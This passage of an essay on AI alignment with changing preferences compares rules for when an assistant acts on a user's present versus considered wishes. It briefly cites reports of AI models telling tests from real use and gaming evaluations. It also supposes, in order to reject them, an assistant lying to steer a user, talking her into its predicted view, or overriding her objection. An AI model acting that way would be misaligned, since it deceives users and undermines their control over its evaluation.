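None of this shows what Maya herself would say. Suppose she is one of the 62% who say yes straight after the favourable scenario. Since only 45% say yes two weeks after balanced reading, at least 17 of every 62 people like her (27%) would have said no under those conditions. The share could be as high as 89%, because some people who said no after the favourable scenario might have said yes after balanced reading. Her assistant could narrow this down only by showing her the other scenario and asking her again later.

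Of the three scenarios from the start of this section, checking the facts should catch the false one, and comparing opposing versions would expose the one-sided one. The balanced and moving scenario might change many people's answers, but the change should last through disclosure and two weeks of ordinary life. If it didn't, that would count against relying on the answers, even if the writer had done nothing wrong.

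### What the test can miss

No scenario is neutral, so a scenario can only be compared with other material that somebody has chosen. Even a fact sheet involves framing, because its author has to decide what comes first. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when researchers had not told it to persuade anyone. Plain formats can also influence people. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments, slanted reviews on cards changed as many minds as the AI did when it hadn't been told to manipulate.

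A change in people's views doesn't by itself show that a scenario manipulated them, because true information also changes views, and should. A test that rejected every scenario with a large effect would reject the ones from which people learned most, and would favour whatever they believed beforehand.

A lasting change in people's views doesn't show that a scenario was fair either. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The AI was arguing for an assigned side, so the effect lasted even though people hadn't been given balanced material. A misleading scenario could also pass a retest after two weeks. Waiting longer would help, but over several months other events would also change people's minds.

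The hardest case is a scenario whose author knows the test. In experiments Tadepalli describes in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. An author that skilled might design a scenario so that its effect survives disclosure and a retest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

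Even an honest author could defeat the test by trying often enough. Suppose it wrongly passes 5% of misleading scenarios. An author who submits 60 misleading versions then has a 95% chance that at least one passes, and will naturally publish that one. This is Armstrong's problem again, with the test in place of people's ratings. Researchers could require authors to register a scenario before testing it and allow each author a single attempt. They could also keep some checks secret, which would work until the author had seen enough results to guess them.

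## Rules that give both a role

Suppose Maya's scenario passes every test of fairness. She still wants to keep her job, but her assistant predicts that after a year's thought she would choose to leave it. The assistant could follow a rule that gives her present preferences one role and her considered views another. There are four main candidates:

1. **Veto.** The assistant does nothing that Maya now objects to. A considered view, whether she has reached it or the assistant has only predicted it, counts as advice.
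2. **Adoption.** A considered view decides the matter once Maya has reached it herself and says that she wants it to stand. Until then, her present preference decides.
3. **Trial.** The assistant helps Maya make a large change only for a limited period, after which she can return to her old life.
4. **Repeated consent.** The assistant acts on a large change only after Maya has agreed to it at several separate times.

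### How each rule works for one person

Under the veto rule, the assistant can show Maya its prediction and its reasons but can't hand in her notice while she objects. This is much less restrictive than ParetoUD, under which any preferences she could come to have may block a policy. Habit or a misread headline may still lead Maya to block something she would have loved. But the veto ends when she changes her mind, so a mistaken veto does limited damage if the assistant raises the subject again and the opportunity is still there.

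The adoption rule gives a different result once Maya has a considered view. Suppose she thinks for a year, decides to leave, and asks her assistant to send her resignation on the first of the month. The day before, she misses an old colleague and tells the assistant not to send it. Under the veto rule, the assistant holds the letter. Under the adoption rule, the assistant sends it, because the decision she reached after a year of thought takes priority over how she feels on one bad day.

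Few people would want an assistant that did this. But if Maya can cancel her considered view with one sentence, the adoption rule works like the veto rule. As a compromise, the assistant could hold the letter, remind her why she decided to go, and ask again in a week. This gives her considered view some weight without overruling her, but it only works when the decision can wait.

An assistant could also satisfy the adoption rule by talking Maya into the view it had predicted. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions change the values by which people later judge it. One safeguard is to have someone other than the assistant ask Maya whether she adopts the view.

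Under the trial rule, Maya might take six months' leave while her firm keeps her job open. Her verdict may depend on when she is asked. People living with a colostomy valued that life more highly than people whose colostomy had been reversed did, and Maya might similarly favour whichever life she was living at the time. She could answer once at the end of her leave and again after a month back at work. If she favours leaving her job both times, she has better evidence than any scenario could give her. If her answers differ, the rule needs a default, and returning to her old job is safer because she can still leave later.

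Maya could also write down in advance what would make the trial a success, such as seeing more of her father without worrying about money. Großmann argues that we should judge an AI's alignment against a target chosen beforehand, as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Otherwise, people can redescribe almost any bad outcome as one that nobody intended. But Maya may learn during her leave that something missing from her list matters more, and holding her to the list would then be a small case of lock-in.

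Repeated consent protects people from acting on an answer they wouldn't usually give. Keswani and colleagues found that in the hardest kidney cases, people departed from their usual answer about 20% of the time. The table shows how often people would pass each of two versions of the rule if Maya's question were equally hard and each answer were independent of the others.

| Person | Says yes three times out of three | Says yes at least twice out of three |
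|---|---|---|
| Usually says yes (80% of the time) | 51% | 90% |
| Says yes half the time | 13% | 50% |
| Usually says no (yes 20% of the time) | 1% | 10% |

Requiring three yeses almost never lets through someone who usually says no, but it also turns away about half the people who usually want the change. Turning that many away may be justified to avoid a permanent mistake, but it isn't when people can easily undo the change.

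The rule must also limit how often the assistant may ask. If it asked every week for a year until it got three yeses in a row, even someone who usually said no would have about a 28% chance of giving them. Maya should also give all her answers before the change begins. If she instead agrees to give up one working day at a time, the earlier steps may change her before she agrees to the later ones.

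### A deadline that decides the matter

Now suppose Maya's firm offers her a pension for life if she leaves and permanently gives up her licence to practise. She has until Friday, and the firm will not repeat the offer. Her first reaction is to refuse, but her assistant predicts that she would accept after a few months' thought.

Under the veto rule, if Maya says no, the offer lapses. But letting it lapse is also permanent. If the assistant needed her approval for that too, she might object to both losing her licence and losing the pension, and the rule would block both options. The assistant would then have to go by which loss she minded less, which is ordinary deference to her present preference.

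The other rules do no better. Maya can't reach a considered view by Friday, so under the adoption rule her first reaction decides. She can't meet the trial rule because the choice is permanent. For the repeated-consent rule, the assistant could ask her on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, but three answers from the same anxious week are hardly separate. Strictly applied, these last two rules forbid accepting the offer, and they allow it to lapse only because they count a lapse as no change.

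The assistant should instead compare what Maya could still do after each choice. If she could retire on reasonable terms in a few years, refusing leaves her more options and is sensible for now. If the firm plans to dismiss its bookkeepers next spring anyway, refusing will not save her job. The assistant can also try to change the options by asking the firm for another month or for permission to keep her licence dormant for a year.

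If the firm refuses and both choices close off equally important options, Maya should still decide. Her assistant may be right that she would come to want the pension, but it can tell her so on Thursday, and she can take the prediction into account. If she is unconscious in hospital until Saturday, however, someone has to act on a guess, and the best guide is what she would say on waking, as with any unconscious patient.

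Maya could also leave instructions for such emergencies, like "if I can't decide in time, keep me employable." The assistant would then be following a rule she had adopted. But she would have written it without this pension in mind, so the assistant should ask her again if it can.

### A change that some accept and others reject

Suppose the government offers every adult in Maya's town an income if all local employers hand their paid work to AI. Of the town's 10,000 adults, 6,000 want to accept and 4,000 do not. The town must accept or reject the offer for everyone.

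If everyone had a veto, almost nothing could change. Even if each adult had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 22,000. The veto would also protect some people's present preferences by frustrating other people's. Maya's assistant can respect her veto over her own savings, but the town needs another way to decide about its economy.

The adoption rule has a similar problem. If 500 residents deliberate for a weekend and decide in favour, only those 500 have reached a considered view, and the other 9,500 have not adopted it. The others could read the group's reasons and then vote, but many would vote on their first reaction.

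A two-year trial would include people who had refused it, and it would be hard to guarantee them a way back. Maya, for example, can return to bookkeeping only if her clients and her training college are still there, so the town would have to pay to keep offices and colleges going during the trial. A vote at the end could also be misleading. If 1,500 opponents had moved away by then, support would have risen from 60% to 71% without anyone changing their mind. The town could avoid this by letting people who had left vote too.

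Repeated votes are better at filtering out a shared mood, such as enthusiasm after everyone watches the same film about free mornings. They don't help a steady minority. If 60% usually favour the plan and everyone strays from their usual answer 20% of the time, about 56% will vote yes each time, and the plan will pass no matter how often the town votes.

The four rules are for choosing between one person's answers at different times. If Maya gives up something now for her later self, she at least becomes the person who benefits. When 6,000 people outvote 4,000, the 4,000 may never benefit, and the town has to decide what it owes them. It could let some firms opt out, pay for people to move, or require a larger majority.

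### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that all these rules still aim at satisfying preferences. They think it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person whose preferences change or conflict across contexts, as Maya's do. They accept that an AI can learn a score for people's preferences in narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. For a general assistant, they prefer norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it would negotiate. AI systems with other roles would have other norms.

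Human professions offer some guidance on what a good assistant may do for someone who is undecided. A lawyer who can't reach a client before a deadline may file a claim that the client can later withdraw. Similarly, a norm could let Maya's assistant reserve a place on the course while she thinks. In the town, an assistant might have to explain the plan to Maya and help her argue her side, while a system advising the council would have to present both sides.

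Großmann raises an objection to a related proposal by Gabriel and Keeling, under which a fair process would produce the principles for AI. He finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but thinks people would then have to work out what makes a process fair. Negotiated norms face the same problem. The negotiators might speak from their present preferences or from considered views, and some might have just spent an afternoon in a scenario like Maya's. They would also be writing norms for a society that none of them had lived in.

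Still, people who disagree about the future of work can often agree on how an assistant should behave. Someone who dreads the end of paid work and someone who longs for it would both want the assistant to tell them who could cut the monthly income. Role-based norms are therefore more promising for guiding how Maya's assistant treats her than for deciding what her town should become.

### A floor that no preference may override

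Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, have a different worry about negotiation, that people with bad values may agree on bad norms. They propose three fixed constraints instead: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these, an AI should solve the user's actual problem as competently as possible, but it may never break a constraint to do its task better. Refusing always satisfies all three, so the AI refuses when it has no other acceptable option.

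They argue that people say they want honesty but reward AI systems for agreeing with them. They also expect an AI trained only to produce good outcomes to discover useful lies, since inflated confidence can help people stick to a treatment or train for a marathon. Suppose Maya's assistant calculates that a fully informed Maya would want someone to frighten her out of bookkeeping by falsely telling her that her firm was about to close. The floor forbids this lie even if the calculation is correct, and it also forbids a flattering lie that Maya would enjoy today.

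The constraints can conflict. Kazeev and Phan discuss the European "right to be forgotten", a law that can require search results to leave out information about a person. They think an AI should comply as narrowly as the law allows and disclose that it has left something out. A law that required false statements would be worse. If a future government ordered every assistant to say that the monthly income could never be cut, an assistant could refuse to discuss the income if the law allowed silence. Otherwise, its developer would have to obey or leave the market.

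The floor does not settle Maya's main question. Where people disagree about goals, Kazeev and Phan treat choosing between those goals as a legitimate trade-off above the floor, and whether to keep paid work seems to be such a choice. On Friday, the assistant would have to describe the pension truthfully, but it could lawfully and honestly help Maya accept or refuse it.

The floor also doesn't rule out every way of steering her. Kazeev and Phan forbid strategic omissions but allow the framing and emphasis an honest doctor might use. Failing to tell her who could cut the income would probably break their rule, but describing a dazzling choir scene and then covering the risk in one dull sentence might not.

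The floor also depends on preferences more than its name suggests. Kazeev and Phan appeal to considered views when they defend it as what people want "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". If people decided after careful reflection that they wanted comforting lies from an AI companion, this defence would fail. Kazeev and Phan could reply that accuracy can be judged without anyone's approval, for example by checking whether forecasts come true. But even if accuracy can be measured this way, a person may still ask why they can't choose to do without it.

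How strictly to enforce the floor is also partly a commercial question. Kazeev and Phan accept that users will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch, so they would let the assistant write the pitch but not invent a customer testimonial. They want its standard of honesty to be higher than society's, and they expect developers to tighten it as institutions allow.

The floor can still be combined with any of the four rules. Each of them needs something like it, because if Maya vetoes a plan after her assistant has lied to her about it, we learn little from the veto about what she wants.

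### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies mostly on judgement. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to interpret a user's immediate wishes "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way.

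This is close to the veto rule for decisions that are Maya's own. Claude could advise Maya to keep the course, then cancel it if she insisted. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They admit that it is hard to decide how much latitude to give users when autonomy conflicts with wellbeing.

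Anthropic's guidelines for Claude treat reliance on it as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Their example is someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. That person's reflective view is easy to guess, and getting the code will hardly change it. But if Maya relied on Claude for ten years in an economy without jobs, she might endorse this afterwards only because it had changed her. The guidelines don't specify whether her view before or after the change should count.

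Askell and colleagues say that clear rules make most sense where mistakes are very serious, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Both conditions can hold when someone makes a permanent choice about a transformed future. By their reasoning, an explicit rule might be better than judgement for a choice like Maya's pension.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

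Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that comes close to the adoption rule. OpenAI wants its GPT models to consider what a user might think after learning important facts, noticing effects they had missed, or thinking longer about the choice. A model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself.

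So a GPT model could tell Maya that she might come to want the pension, but it could not accept the pension for her on that basis. The passage gives less guidance if she can't answer before Friday. OpenAI also warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". That rules out the model deciding for Maya's town, but leaves open how the town should decide and whether first reactions or considered views should count.

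Mowshowitz complains that several reasons already support the answers to many of the new examples, so these examples teach a model little about difficult cases. The angry email example seems to have this weakness. The sender will probably regret the email because of values they already held when they wrote it, whereas Maya might approve of leaving work only because of values she acquired afterwards.

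Newsroom America reports that the new version also explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. A model's memory could therefore show that Maya typed yes from inside a scenario, but the model would still have to determine how much weight to give her answer. The provisions on supporting human agency are defaults, and users can override many of OpenAI's defaults. If they can override these, Maya could tell the model to stop asking whether she had thought things through, and her present preference would then determine whether it helped her reflect at all.
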